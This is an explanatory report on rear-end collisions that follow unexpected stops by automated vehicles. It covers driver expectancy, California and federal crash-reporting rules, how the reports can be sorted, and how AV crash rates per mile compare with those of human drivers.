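# Unexpected stops by automated vehicles: the collisions that follow and how to prevent them

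## What other road users expect and how an automated vehicle can surprise them

An automated vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself within set conditions. AVs sometimes stop, hesitate or restart where the people around them expect them to keep going, and the most common result is that a human driver hits them from behind. In one ordinary case, a Waymo AV was waiting at a red light. When the light turned green, it began to move, then stopped again to yield to oncoming traffic entering the junction. A passenger car behind it hit its rear bumper at about 5 mph. *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* (Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues, 2026) reprints this account as an example of a crash in which an AV's caution during a turn surprised another driver.

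In trial operation, an AV drives on public roads with a safety driver who can take over, while in driverless operation no human sits at the controls. The difference matters after a collision because a safety driver who brakes or steers in the last second changes what the driver behind has to respond to. The term AV does not include driver-assistance systems, which help a human who remains the driver.

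The time gap available to the driver behind is the number of seconds the following vehicle needs, at its present speed, to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. At 5 mph a car covers about 2.2 metres a second, so with two metres between the bumpers the gap is roughly 0.9 seconds. People accept gaps like that when a queue moves off, presumably because they assume the car in front will keep moving.

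### Where drivers' expectations come from

Traffic engineers call that assumption expectancy, meaning what a road user, from experience, assumes another will do next. The idea came from psychology and reached highway engineering in the 1960s. Alexander and Lunenfeld (1986), in *Driver Expectancy in Highway Design and Traffic Operations*, a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration, defined it more broadly as a driver's readiness to respond to events and information "in predictable and successful ways". They distinguished long-term expectancies, which drivers bring to a trip from habit, upbringing and culture, from short-term ones, which can form within a few miles of driving. Most American drivers expect a freeway exit on the right because most exits are there, but local drivers in an area with many left exits will expect one on the left. After several sharp bends, each with a warning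 sign, a driver expects the next sharp bend to have a sign too, and may take an unsigned one too fast.

An expectancy is hard to drop once it has formed. Alexander and Lunenfeld used to show audiences three series of numbers, 3-6-9, 3-9-27 and 3-14-159, and ask what came next. The first two are progressions built on three, and the last is the opening digits of pi. Out of more than 5,000 people, three recognised pi before they were given a clue.

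In *Expecting the unexpected*, a doctoral thesis on how drivers deal with one another at junctions, Houtenbos (2008) argued that the same mechanism probably applies to what drivers expect of other people, as well as of roads and signs. These expectations come partly from formal rules. At an unmarked junction in the Netherlands, for instance, a driver must give way to traffic from the right. In practice, whether the driver waits also depends on the other car's distance and speed, which acts as an informal rule. If enough drivers at a particular junction depart from the written rule, others come to expect them to do so.

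Drivers also base their expectations on the movement they have just seen, which is often ambiguous. Houtenbos gives the example of a cyclist who sees a car slow as it nears a junction. The cyclist may conclude that the driver is about to turn, or that the driver has noticed the cyclist and means to yield.

In the Waymo collision, all of these sources gave other road users reason to expect the AV to keep moving. The green light allowed the queue to go, a driver who has started into a junction has usually picked a gap already, and the AV was visibly rolling forward.

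Expectations affect where people look as well as what they predict. Houtenbos cites Finnish research on collisions between cars and bicycles, in which drivers turning right looked left for cars and hit cyclists they had not thought to look for. A driver waiting behind an AV to turn right has the same reason to look left, away from the AV. Current American guidance, the National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), largely keeps the older account, in which road users form expectations from what they met earlier on the road and process unexpected situations more slowly than expected ones.

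An expectancy violation, then, is behaviour outside the range another road user was prepared for, whether or not it is lawful. Andriola and colleagues also count behaviour at the tail of that range, which the other driver would have thought possible but unlikely. So surprise comes in degrees, and Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, tried to put numbers on it. One measure that these Waymo researchers tested is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer gave to an event beforehand:

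S(x) = −log P(x)

Suppose the driver behind thinks the car ahead has a 95% chance of rolling on and a 5% chance of stopping. If surprise is measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability, rolling on scores about 0.05 and stopping scores about 3.0. For another driver, who has followed AVs before and thinks a stop is as likely as not, the same stop scores only about 0.7, so surprise depends on the observer's expectations as well as on the manoeuvre.

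To use such measures in real traffic, Dinparastdjadid and colleagues used a machine-learned model that predicts a spread of possible future positions for each road user. They calculated surprisal by comparing a vehicle's actual position with the model's prediction from one second earlier. In one test case, a car braked abruptly to a stop in the middle of a right turn, forcing the driver behind to respond. A human was driving the car that stopped, and a nearby Waymo vehicle recorded the scene. The method is limited because the model's prediction stands in for the expectation of a real driver, who may have been looking elsewhere.

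### Lawful stops, mistaken stops and human rule-breaking

Many stops that surprise people are lawful but unusual. In November 2015, a Google Lexus preparing to turn right on a red light in Mountain View, California, came to a full stop, signalled, and crept forward to get a better view. The driver behind had also stopped, then began to roll and hit the Lexus at 4 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015). Nothing in that account suggests that the Lexus broke a rule, but a driver could mistake creeping forward for leaving and see no reason to wait. Google's cars also stopped abruptly when their sensors detected a pedestrian near the edge of the pavement who might step out, where many human drivers would have carried on.

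An automated vehicle can also stop by mistake, when the system misreads the scene and there is nothing to stop for. Early Google cars sometimes treated a badly parked car as one about to pull out, and a driver approaching a red light fast as one about to run it. Dice's *Google Cars’ Biggest Enemy* (2015) recounts that they took evasive action in the second situation. The plainest version of this fault is braking for a hazard that does not exist, which engineers call phantom braking.

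A driver following an AV may be unable to tell a lawful stop from a mistaken one, and a short written account may not settle the question. It is unclear from the Waymo narrative, for example, whether the oncoming traffic was close enough to require a stop. Andriola and colleagues therefore list several possible explanations for collisions of this type, including that the AV misjudged the conflict ahead or that the following driver misjudged the AV's braking. The explanation matters because the remedies differ. A mistaken stop calls for better perception and prediction. If the stop was correct, engineers can still ask whether the AV should have set off at all, or whether it could have made its intention clearer.

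Sometimes a human driver surprises the automated vehicle. In another crash that Andriola and colleagues describe, an Audi rolled through a stop sign and hit the right rear of a Lexus AV in trial operation. The AV had begun to brake in response to the Audi's speed and path, and the safety driver took over just before the impact. The AV's route through the junction was safe only if the Audi's driver obeyed the sign.

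These categories can combine in a single event. In 2017 a driver rear-ended an AV from Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, while it was braking to avoid a vehicle drifting into its lane, according to Transport Topics' *It’s No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can’t Hear You*. The AV responded reasonably to a human driver's drift, but its braking may have surprised the driver behind it.

An AV can also surprise other road users by failing to stop. A driverless Cruise vehicle was passing through a junction on green when a fire truck with its emergency lights on entered and struck it. Andriola and colleagues attribute the surprise to the AV, even though it had the green light, because a fire crew expects other traffic to give way.

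### Fault and contribution

In a collision from behind, police and insurers usually assign fault, or legal blame, to the following driver. That driver chooses the time gap and can see the vehicle in front, which may have to stop for something that nobody behind can see. Tony Cervone, a GM spokesman, made a similar argument in ConsumerAffairs' 2017 article *Autonomous car companies report getting rear-ended in most crashes, blame driver error*. He wrote that none of the company's crashes that year was the AV's fault, and that drivers who were distracted or failed to maintain "an adequate stopping distance" were among the biggest causes of all accidents.

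Contribution is separate from fault. A party contributed to a crash if different behaviour by that party would have prevented it. The opening collision would not have happened if the follower had waited a moment longer, or if the AV had stayed at the line until the oncoming traffic had passed. Both therefore contributed, even if an insurer assigns all the fault to one of them.

Before many AVs were on public roads, Houtenbos argued that a crash requires both a deviation from the norm and a failure by others to compensate for it. Drivers deviate far more often than they crash, so other drivers must be compensating for them nearly all the time. After an accident, however, people look for the road user who deviated and assume that only that person could have prevented it.

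Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving safety for almost 30 years, argues in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that crashes matter even when the AV is not at fault. He imagines a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly, or harder than people do, so that drivers used to human traffic keep running into it. The other drivers are at fault every time, but if the robotaxi has twice as many crashes as a human driver would, its passengers are still twice as likely to get hurt. Koopman is responding to the case for counting only crashes in which the AV was at fault, which is that a company should not suffer in public opinion for crashes it did not cause, and that a road system full of cars that are never at fault might have far fewer crashes.

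Koopman also describes a real crash in which a robotaxi turned across the path of a speeding oncoming car, injuring one person in each vehicle. The company said the other driver was most at fault, which may well be right, but the turn was still a bad decision.

The contribution test can be applied too broadly, because nearly any crash would have gone differently if the car in front had acted differently. An AV that brakes for a child contributes to the rear-end collision that follows in the same sense as one that brakes for a shadow. For prevention, the useful test is whether the AV could have done something else that was safe for everyone, including the person it stopped for.

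Disputes over individual crashes tend to conflate who was at fault with whether the AV moved unpredictably. When a motorcyclist named Nilsson sued GM over a collision with one of its AVs in San Francisco, the company cited a police report's finding that Nilsson had merged into the AV's lane before it was safe. Nilsson's lawyer called the AV's action "unpredictable and dangerous" and held GM wholly responsible, according to Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*. The police finding concerns only the merge, so the AV may also have moved unpredictably.

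### The early public dispute

Developers and their critics were already arguing about this in 2015, when the cars were being tested. That May, after the Associated Press used California's records to reveal the first accidents, Chris Urmson, the director of Google's project, wrote that "not once was the self-driving car the cause of the accident" (Fortune, 2015). TechRadar's *Dear humans, please stop crashing into Google's self-driving cars* quotes his stronger claim from July that "the clear theme is human error and inattention."

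Urmson's example was a collision on 1 July, which Matthews (2015) describes in *A Google self-driving car was rear-ended once again*. A Google Lexus was approaching a green light with traffic backed up on the far side of the junction. The Lexus and two other cars braked to avoid getting stuck in the middle, and a driver hit the Lexus from behind. It is difficult to blame robotic driving for this collision, because the other cars stopped for the same reason and Urmson thought the driver behind had not been watching the road.

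Other observers thought the collisions showed a problem with the cars. MPR News' *Driverless cars not smart enough to handle dumb humans* (2015) repeated the design scholar Donald Norman's remark, from The New York Times, that "the real problem is that the car is too safe". Brandon Schoettle, co-author of a University of Michigan study which found that AVs had never been at fault, told reporters that the cars stopped or slowed where a human might not, "taking drivers behind them off guard". As Schoettle recognized, this is compatible with the study's finding. But Schoettle said only that surprise could account for the slow-speed collisions from behind, not that it did.

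Google rejected the idea that careful cars cause crashes. But Dmitri Dolgov, the project's principal engineer, also compared the cars to "a cautious student driver or a grandma" and said the company was working to make them more aggressive so that other people would understand what the cars were doing. Its engineers had already programmed them to inch forward at four-way stops to show that they were going next. This work suggests that the inattention of others did not explain everything. A Mountain View police officer had also pulled over a Google car for holding up traffic at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone and warned the two engineers aboard that they were creating a hazard. These accounts all come from one Insurance Journal article.

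By 2017 the argument was about Cruise. Koopman suggested to ConsumerAffairs that the cars might be getting hit because they "don't drive the same way that people do", which would leave other drivers with the wrong expectations. Mike Ramsey, an analyst at Gartner, said "They drive like robots" and "that's why they get hit." A Cruise spokeswoman answered that the crash reports spoke for themselves, but Transport Topics observed that California's reports assigned no blame and gave only terse summaries, so they could hardly settle this point. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had written that its cars should emulate human driving "with the human mistakes omitted". In *As Calif. AV Population Doubles, So Do Crashes* (Bigelow, 2018), John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a California campaign group, repeated the critics' case, saying the cars "do not behave the way a human driver expects a car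 to behave".

The developers and their critics were each partly right. The developers were mostly discussing who was at fault, and they were probably right in most of these cases, though they were judging their own cars. The critics were discussing whether the cars' behavior contributed to the collisions, but they had little direct evidence of what the following drivers had expected. When Andriola and colleagues read the crash narratives years later, they found violations by both AVs and humans, with AVs hesitating in turns and humans running stop signs and red lights. However, those narratives came from the companies, and a company's account of its own car seldom records what the driver behind was thinking.

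To prevent these collisions, investigators have to sort the reports by what happened, compare AVs fairly with human drivers, and reconstruct individual crashes to learn why the following driver did not stop. Engineers have to decide when and where the vehicle should stop, whether at an amber light, in the middle of a turn or when it cannot continue its trip, and how it can show people nearby what it intends to do.

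## Sorting the collision reports: what happened and what the reports leave out

Most of what the public knows about collisions with AVs comes from reports that the companies themselves must file with two American agencies. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that AVs need on the state's roads, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety nationwide. The agencies have not counted the same collisions, and both have recently changed their rules, so a fall in reported minor collisions doesn't necessarily mean that fewer happened.

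### Who writes the reports and what triggers one

California's report is a three-page form called OL 316. Until April 2026, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations required a manufacturer to file one within ten days after any collision on a public road that damaged property or hurt or killed someone. The rule set no minimum severity, so manufacturers had to report even a scratched bumper.

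The manufacturer writes the report and certifies it under penalty of perjury. It may attach a police report, but no police officer fills in the form. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Reports* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the form's layout. The first page identifies the company, vehicle, time and place, and has a diagram for marking the damage. The next page covers the other party and has space for a narrative. The last page has checkboxes for matters such as weather, lighting, the type of collision and what each vehicle was doing beforehand. The instructions printed on Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) allow a company to write "unk", for unknown, if it lacks information about the other party.

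The California rule covered only vehicles on testing permits, with or without a safety driver. Companies with deployment permits, which allow a full commercial service, did not have to send crash reports to the DMV but did so anyway, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since 28 April 2026, new regulations have required companies to report crashes in the federal format, whichever permit they hold.

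The federal reports date from 2021, when NHTSA issued a Standing General Order to a list of manufacturers and operators. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company on the list must report a crash if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The report is due within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if any vehicle involved strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an air bag deploys, or if a vehicle needs towing. Reports of milder crashes are due by the middle of the following month.

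The order treats an AV as involved in a collision, even without contact, if its braking, steering or other behaviour contributed to another vehicle's impact, or if someone alleges that it did. This test is close to one of contribution rather than fault, and it covers some collisions between two human-driven vehicles near an AV.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report a milder crash if it caused any injury or property damage, according to the law firm Buchalter's guide, *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). A company must now report such a crash only if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000, if the AV was the only vehicle involved, or if the AV struck another vehicle or an object. It therefore no longer has to file a federal report when a human driver bumps the back of a waiting AV and does $800 of damage, but it still must when an AV does $800 of damage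 to the car in front.

This asymmetry can change the pattern of crashes seen in the reports. Suppose a company's fleet has 100 crashes, all reportable under the old threshold. Sixty are hits from behind, and 30 of those do no more than $1,000 of damage. If all the other crashes remain reportable, the company now files 70 reports, and the share of hits from behind falls from 60% to 43% with no change in how anyone drives. The real effect is hard to estimate, since the company judges the likely cost and even a gentle knock can damage an expensive bumper. Companies still reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing.

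California's record may now be losing the same minor collisions. The 2026 changes expand collision reporting for commercial services, as the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). But the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) also requires collision reports to align with the June 2025 federal order. If that means using the federal damage threshold as well as the federal format, the state has given up the only American record with no minimum damage requirement.

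Combining the two sources also requires removing duplicates, because one minor collision in San Francisco could produce both a state and a federal report. NHTSA warns that the federal data contain duplicates too, since several companies may report the same crash with different details, so the totals in its charts can exceed the number of crashes. A company may also ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative as confidential business information. Tesla does this with almost everything important in its reports, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), so outsiders have little information for sorting its crashes.

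### A way to sort the reports

A reader can find the collisions that may have followed an unexpected stop by sorting the reports by whether the AV was moving or stopped, its mode, the reason for any stop, the other party's movement, and whether the collision happened at a junction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) coded California reports in much the same way in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*.

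Driving mode is the first thing to sort by, because OL 316 also covers collisions in which a human was driving the test vehicle. In *Descriptive analysis of reports on autonomous vehicle collisions in California*, Pokorny and Høye (2022) reviewed 208 reports from January 2021 to June 2022. The AV was in autonomous mode in 45% of them and in manual mode in 41%. In the remaining 14%, the automation had disengaged just before the collision. Rear-end collisions made up 62% of the autonomous-mode cases in 2021 and 69% in early 2022, compared with 40% and 52% of all reports. A count that ignores mode will therefore understate how often people run into AVs that are driving themselves. Noting whether a safety driver was aboard also helps separate trial from driverless operation.

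Sorting reports by whether the AV was moving or stopped groups an AV that had stood at a red light for half a minute with one that had stopped a second earlier. Only the second is likely to surprise anyone, so the sorter should note how long the AV had been stationary if the narrative gives any clue.

The reason for a stop matters most for prevention, but it is also the least reliable part of the reports. Li and colleagues distinguished waiting at a signal, stopping in traffic, and yielding while going straight, turning right or turning left. They also recorded whether the AV was yielding to oncoming traffic, cross traffic or the vehicle in front. Robotaxi services add stops to pick up and drop off passengers. Anyone sorting the reports also needs a category for stops with no confirmed reason. In one crash that Understanding AI describes, a Waymo began to move, then stopped and put on its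 hazard lights, and the company did not explain why. In another, Waymo attributed the stop to "detection of a potential nearby emergency vehicle", though there may not have been one.

The other party's movement helps distinguish a driver surprised by an AV's stop from one who would have hit anything in that spot. Andriola and colleagues found that the second most common sequence in crashes with a stopped AV was a vehicle reversing into it, often out of a parking space. Such a crash belongs in a count of crashes with stopped AVs, but it isn't evidence of what a following driver expects.

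Li and colleagues kept only the crashes that happened in autonomous mode and involved one other party, which left 322. Of these, 51% happened on the approach to a junction, where queues form, and 11% in the centre, where paths cross.

The table below shows the procedure applied to three narratives that Andriola and colleagues reprint. Two of them, about the Waymo that stopped again after a green light and the Lexus hit by an Audi, appeared earlier in the discussion of expectancy.

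| | Waymo at a green light | Waymo turning right on red | Lexus and Audi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous until the safety driver took over just before impact |
| Moving or stopped | Stopped, just after setting off | Not stated | Moving and braking |
| Reason | Yielding to oncoming traffic | Yielding to cross traffic | Braking for the Audi |
| Other party | Moving forward from behind, hit at about 5 mph | Moving forward from behind, hit at about 3 mph | Crossing after rolling through a stop sign |
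| Junction | Yes, traffic light | Yes, traffic light | Yes, stop sign |

The Waymo at the green light is a clear candidate for an unexpected stop, but the right turn on red is less certain. The company wrote that its vehicle was "preparing" to turn and "yielding", which could mean it was standing still or creeping forward like the Google Lexus in Mountain View. A driver who hits a stationary car at a red light has much less excuse than one who hits a car that had been creeping forward.

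The Lexus crash shows how loose sorting can misclassify a collision. The Audi came from the side but damaged the Lexus's right rear corner, so a reader who sorted by the position of the damage might file the crash as a hit from behind. The crash is also hard to sort by driving mode. A researcher who keeps only crashes in which the AV was driving at the moment of impact would drop it. Andriola and colleagues kept it, and it would count under the current federal order because the system was engaged within the 30 seconds before impact.

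### What the sorted reports show

Rear-end collisions were the most frequent type from the start. Favarò and colleagues (2017) found this in a sample of only 26 collisions from September 2014 to March 2017, with the AV not at fault in 85% of cases. Their study predates driverless operation and is now mainly of historical interest, but larger studies of the same trial period agreed with it. Pokorny and Høye summarize one from 2019, in which another vehicle had struck the AV from behind in 59% of 115 collisions, nearly always at very low speed.

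More recent figures appear to disagree, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Crashes | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokorny and Høye | 93 in autonomous mode, 2021 to mid-2022 | 62% in 2021, 69% in 2022 | All rear-end collisions |
| Andriola and colleagues | 555 in autonomous mode, 2014 to 2023 | 53% | All rear-end collisions |
| Alam and colleagues | 970 in any mode, 2014 to 2026 | 27% | Another vehicle hitting a stopped AV from behind |
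| Understanding AI | 78 serious driverless Waymo crashes, 2025 to 2026 | 62% | Another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind |

The low figure comes from Alam and colleagues, who had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model answer 25 questions about each California report and then sorted the answers by fixed rules. Their largest category was stopped AVs hit from behind, with 266 reports (27.4%). This category excludes AVs that were still moving when they were hit, while the total includes collisions in which a human was driving the AV. The next largest categories were a mixed or ambiguous group (21.9%), side-on conflicts at junctions (18.6%), and lane changes and merges (16.1%).

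Alam and colleagues also divided the collisions with stopped AVs into subtypes. They put more than half into a subtype called stopped rear-end, which describes the kind of impact. They put the rest into subtypes that describe the setting or reason, such as a junction, a traffic stop, or an obstruction or uncertainty. So for collisions in which a driver hit the AV from behind, the subtype doesn't show why the AV had stopped.

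Andriola and colleagues did more to keep the order of events. They took Cruise and Waymo crashes from both reporting systems, removed duplicates and crashes during manual driving, and rewrote each narrative as a chain of coded events. In the most common chain for right-turn crashes, the AV turned right, stopped and yielded, and a second vehicle then hit it. Software scored the difference between any two chains as the lowest total of edits needed to turn one into the other, counting 1 for adding or deleting an event and 2 for replacing one.

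Under this scoring, replacing the right turn with a left turn counts as a difference of 2. Deleting the turn and the yielding, which leaves only an AV that stopped and a vehicle that hit it, also counts as 2. The measure therefore places a right-turn crash as close to a plain stopping crash as to a left-turn crash. If a company's narrative omits the turn, the crash may end up in the stopping group even though the software worked correctly. The clustering produced 13 groups of AV crashes and 16 of human-driver crashes, which the researchers matched by context.

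For comparison, they used 39,270 crashes of one or more vehicles, all human-driven, from a federal sample covering 2016 to 2021, and kept only those in urban areas of western states. Of the AV crashes, 68.5% happened at junctions, compared with 34.9% of the human-driven crashes. The mix of signals and stop signs was similar in both sets, so the researchers concluded that AVs have difficulty with junctions in general rather than with one kind of traffic control.

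That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the comparison supports. Robotaxis spent those years mostly on city streets full of junctions, while human drivers in the same urban areas also used freeways. The federal sample also draws on police reports, and drivers seldom call the police about a 3 mph bump at a traffic light, but AV companies had to report such collisions. Both differences would raise the share of AV collisions that occur at junctions, even if AVs handled junctions as well as people do.

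The contrast in turning crashes is harder to attribute to missing reports. Rear-end collisions made up 88.9% of the crashes in which an AV was turning right and 83.3% of those in which it was turning left. In the matching human crashes, the most common type was an angle collision, in which one vehicle hits another coming from a different direction. These made up 60.7% of the right-turn crashes and 68.9% of the left-turn ones. Human drivers who misjudge a gap tend to go and get hit from the side, while AVs tend to wait and get hit from behind. The missing minor crashes probably account for some of this contrast, since rear-end collisions are often minor, but a reporting threshold does not explain why AVs stop and yield halfway through a turn.

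Crashes in which an AV slowed or stopped outside a turn made up a larger share of the total, 31.4%. Roughly three-quarters of them happened at junctions, while most of the matching human crashes happened elsewhere. A quarter of the crashes in which the AV was slowing down were at stop signs, compared with 0.3% of the matching human crashes. Many of the narratives in this group involved an AV waiting for a passenger, which the researchers took as a possible sign that the stopping place was badly chosen.

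Two other patterns had no separate human counterpart. In one, a vehicle changed lanes in front of the AV, the AV slowed, and a third vehicle hit it from behind. These collisions may have happened because the AV braked harder than a human driver would, but Andriola and colleagues could not confirm this from the narratives. In the other, both vehicles had already stopped, usually at a red light, and the driver behind rolled forward into the AV. The AV's stop seems unlikely to have surprised a driver who had already stopped behind it, unless the AV made a small movement that the report does not mention.

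Andriola and colleagues found expectancy violations by both AVs and human drivers in fairly small groups of crashes. The AVs' hesitation appeared in the two turning groups, which held 76 of the 555 crashes, and specifically in permissive turns, which a driver may make only when there is a gap in other traffic. The human drivers' violations of signs and signals, and the AV's failure to yield to a fire truck, appeared in the crossing-paths group, which held 36. Not every crash in these groups necessarily involved a violation. The researchers quoted only two narratives from each set and did not publish a count of violations.

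They found no narrative in which a disagreement over an amber light had led to a crash, and recommended such disagreements for future study. Pokorny and Høye, however, cite the 2019 study for the claim that AVs often get hit because they brake abruptly when the light turns amber. The two accounts may differ because a company can truthfully write that its vehicle stopped at a traffic light without recording when the light changed.

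Turning crashes became a smaller share of AV crashes over time, while the share of slowing and stopping crashes held roughly steady. Andriola and colleagues suggest that the companies improved their software for turns. That is plausible, but crashes with objects, on narrow streets and between two stationary vehicles made up a growing share in the same years, which alone would lower the turning share. Their data also end in 2023, before most of the growth in driverless services.

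For that later period the best evidence is the Understanding AI review. Its reporters read Waymo's federal reports from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and picked out 78 crashes of driverless vehicles that caused an injury or set off an air bag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including:

- 24 with the Waymo stopped at a stop sign or traffic light
- 13 with the Waymo moving
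- 6 with the Waymo yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle
- 4 after the Waymo had stopped for a passenger
- 1 in which a fast-moving car ran into a line of stopped vehicles

The count is slightly low because it leaves out a crash in Phoenix, where a driver ran into the back of a Waymo that had braked and changed lanes for a dog. The reporters grouped this crash with four in which fault was mixed or unclear.

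These numbers suggest that unexpected stops cause a minority of the serious hits from behind. Stops at red lights and stop signs are highly predictable. The ten stops for passengers or to yield are more likely to have been unexpected, but even adding all 13 moving vehicles would bring the total to only 23 of the 48. This estimate would be too low if some of the 24 Waymos at signs and lights had set off and then stopped again, as the one in the opening example did.

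The review also shows that a hit from behind can lead to a death. In September 2025 a Waymo was pulling into a parking lot when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider later died in hospital.

### What the reports leave out

The most obvious gap is speed. The model that Alam and colleagues used could not establish the other vehicle's speed in 87.9% of reports or the AV's in 75.6%, and it could not place either vehicle in a lane in more than three-quarters. About 117 reports are left with a speed for the other vehicle. Some of the missing speeds may still be in the text, because the researchers told the model to leave an answer blank when it was less than 50% confident. But even a stated speed is often the speed at impact, as in the two Waymo narratives. To work out the time gap, an investigator needs the follower's speed before braking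 and the distance between the vehicles. Without them, the investigator can't tell whether the driver had three seconds to react but was looking at a phone, or was watching the road but had less than a second.

The companies also choose the wording of the reports. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary) filed 805 of the 970 reports that Alam and colleagues studied. When a company writes that its vehicle yielded to oncoming traffic, it both reports a stop and justifies it. Andriola and colleagues coded "yield" as a separate event from "stop", although the need to yield may be only the company's view. They tried to reduce the effect of each company's style by using broad codes, but these cannot show that a company misjudged the traffic.

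Findings about blame have the same weakness. Alam and colleagues used a model to assign responsibility, which it attributed to the other road user in 82.9% of reports and to the AV in 14.0%. Pokorny and Høye, who read the reports by hand, held the other party responsible in 81%. Both teams relied on accounts written by the AV companies, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. Pokorny and Høye warned of a possible bias in the AVs' favour, and Alam and colleagues said their figures reflect responsibility as reported, not the true causes of the collisions.

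Machine coding can also introduce errors. Alam and colleagues found that details of the vehicles' movements did not agree in 70.7% of the reports. They traced three-quarters of these cases to either a conflict within the report or a fault in their own software, but could not say which. They had not yet checked their results against hand-coded reports. Li and colleagues did test their simpler rules, which picked the right type of scenario 98.1% of the time. Their test shows that software can read a report correctly, but the results will still be one-sided if the report is.

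Some published figures are not safe to use because they conflict with other parts of the same document. Andriola and colleagues give the share of AV crashes with injuries as 11.6% in one place and 14.5% in another. Their text describes running red lights as a problem mainly for Cruise, but their table attributes 81% of those crashes to Waymo.

Collision reports also leave out every unexpected stop that ended harmlessly, and we can't tell how risky a given kind of stop is without counting those. California has begun to collect reports of some of them. Since 2023, the state's DMV has asked companies to email it when a vehicle gets stuck and staff have to go out to it (California DMV, *AV Incident Reporting Email Address*, 2023). The 2026 regulations turned this into a formal report of any driverless vehicle that stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue without a human driver.

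The same regulations require reports of hard braking, including where it happened and what kind of object the system was braking for. An event qualifies if the AV loses at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph, while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. But the requirement covers only vehicles on testing permits and only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The data will not include a commercial robotaxi that stops short in a right turn on a 25 mph street, or one that sets off at a green light and stops again from walking pace.

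Finally, the share of crashes that are hits from behind doesn't show how often those hits occur. Suppose a fleet has ten crashes per million miles, four of them hits from behind. If better software prevents five of the other six, the share of hits from behind rises from 40% to 80%, although drivers hit the fleet's vehicles from behind as often as before. A high share may mean that an AV is hit from behind unusually often, or that it has stopped causing most other kinds of crashes. Telling which requires the miles driven and a fair human benchmark.

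## Comparing how often automated and human-driven vehicles are hit from behind

During the California trials, human drivers rear-ended AVs two to five times as often per mile as they rear-ended other human-driven cars. Waymo's driverless cars show no such excess in more serious crashes. Both findings compare collisions per mile driven and depend on which collisions the researchers counted and which human drivers they chose for comparison.

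### What a fair comparison requires

Crash rates for automated and human-driven vehicles are comparable only if they count the same kinds of crash. Dixit and colleagues (2016) put Google's cars at 21.2 crashes per million miles, about forty times the California Highway Patrol figure of 0.5 that they used for comparison. Goodall (2021) points out in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* that Google had to report even contacts that did no damage, while the Highway Patrol's figure covered only crashes in its records. Blanco and colleagues (2016), covering roughly the same years, instead used human drivers whose cars carried cameras and sensors, which also recorded minor crashes. They found 8.8 crashes per million miles for Google's cars, less than half the rate of 20.2 for the human drivers.

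A fair comparison also requires similar roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that human drivers in the San Francisco urban area had 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's safety data page gives a human rate of 6.71 for San Francisco. Waymo's figure includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police, which raises the rate by about half. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to the streets. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

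To calculate a rate, researchers also have to know how many miles the vehicles drove, so only some operators can be studied. California made companies with testing permits report the miles they drove in autonomous mode. No national rule requires driverless services to do the same, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough data to calculate a rate.

The human crash rate should also be measured in crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile, because an AV company's mileage covers only its own cars. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. In the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes per million miles. For hits from behind, the researcher should count only the struck vehicle in both the AV and human data.

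A rate based on a few dozen collisions needs a confidence interval, because a fleet with the same underlying risk could easily have had more or fewer collisions by chance.

### The trial-era result

Goodall read 256 California reports from October 2014 to March 2020 and found 122 collisions in which another vehicle struck an AV from behind in autonomous mode. The rates appear to use 113 of these, 58 with the AV stopped and 55 with it moving, probably because the mileage returns ended in November 2019. The counts and rates together imply about 6.55 million miles:

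113 ÷ 6.55 ≈ 17.2 collisions per million miles

For the interval, Goodall treated the count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for independent events that happen at a steady average rate. If the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k collisions is

P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

The 95% interval contains the values of λ that are reasonably consistent with a count of 113. At the lower limit, λ is about 93.1, and the probability of a count of 113 or more is 2.5%. At the upper limit, λ is about 135.9, and a count of 113 or fewer has the same probability. Dividing both limits by 6.55 gives 14.2 to 20.7 per million miles, the interval Goodall published. A quick approximation, 113 plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, gives nearly the same result.

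This interval accounts only for random variation in the count, not for the possibility that a different mix of companies or streets would have produced a different rate.

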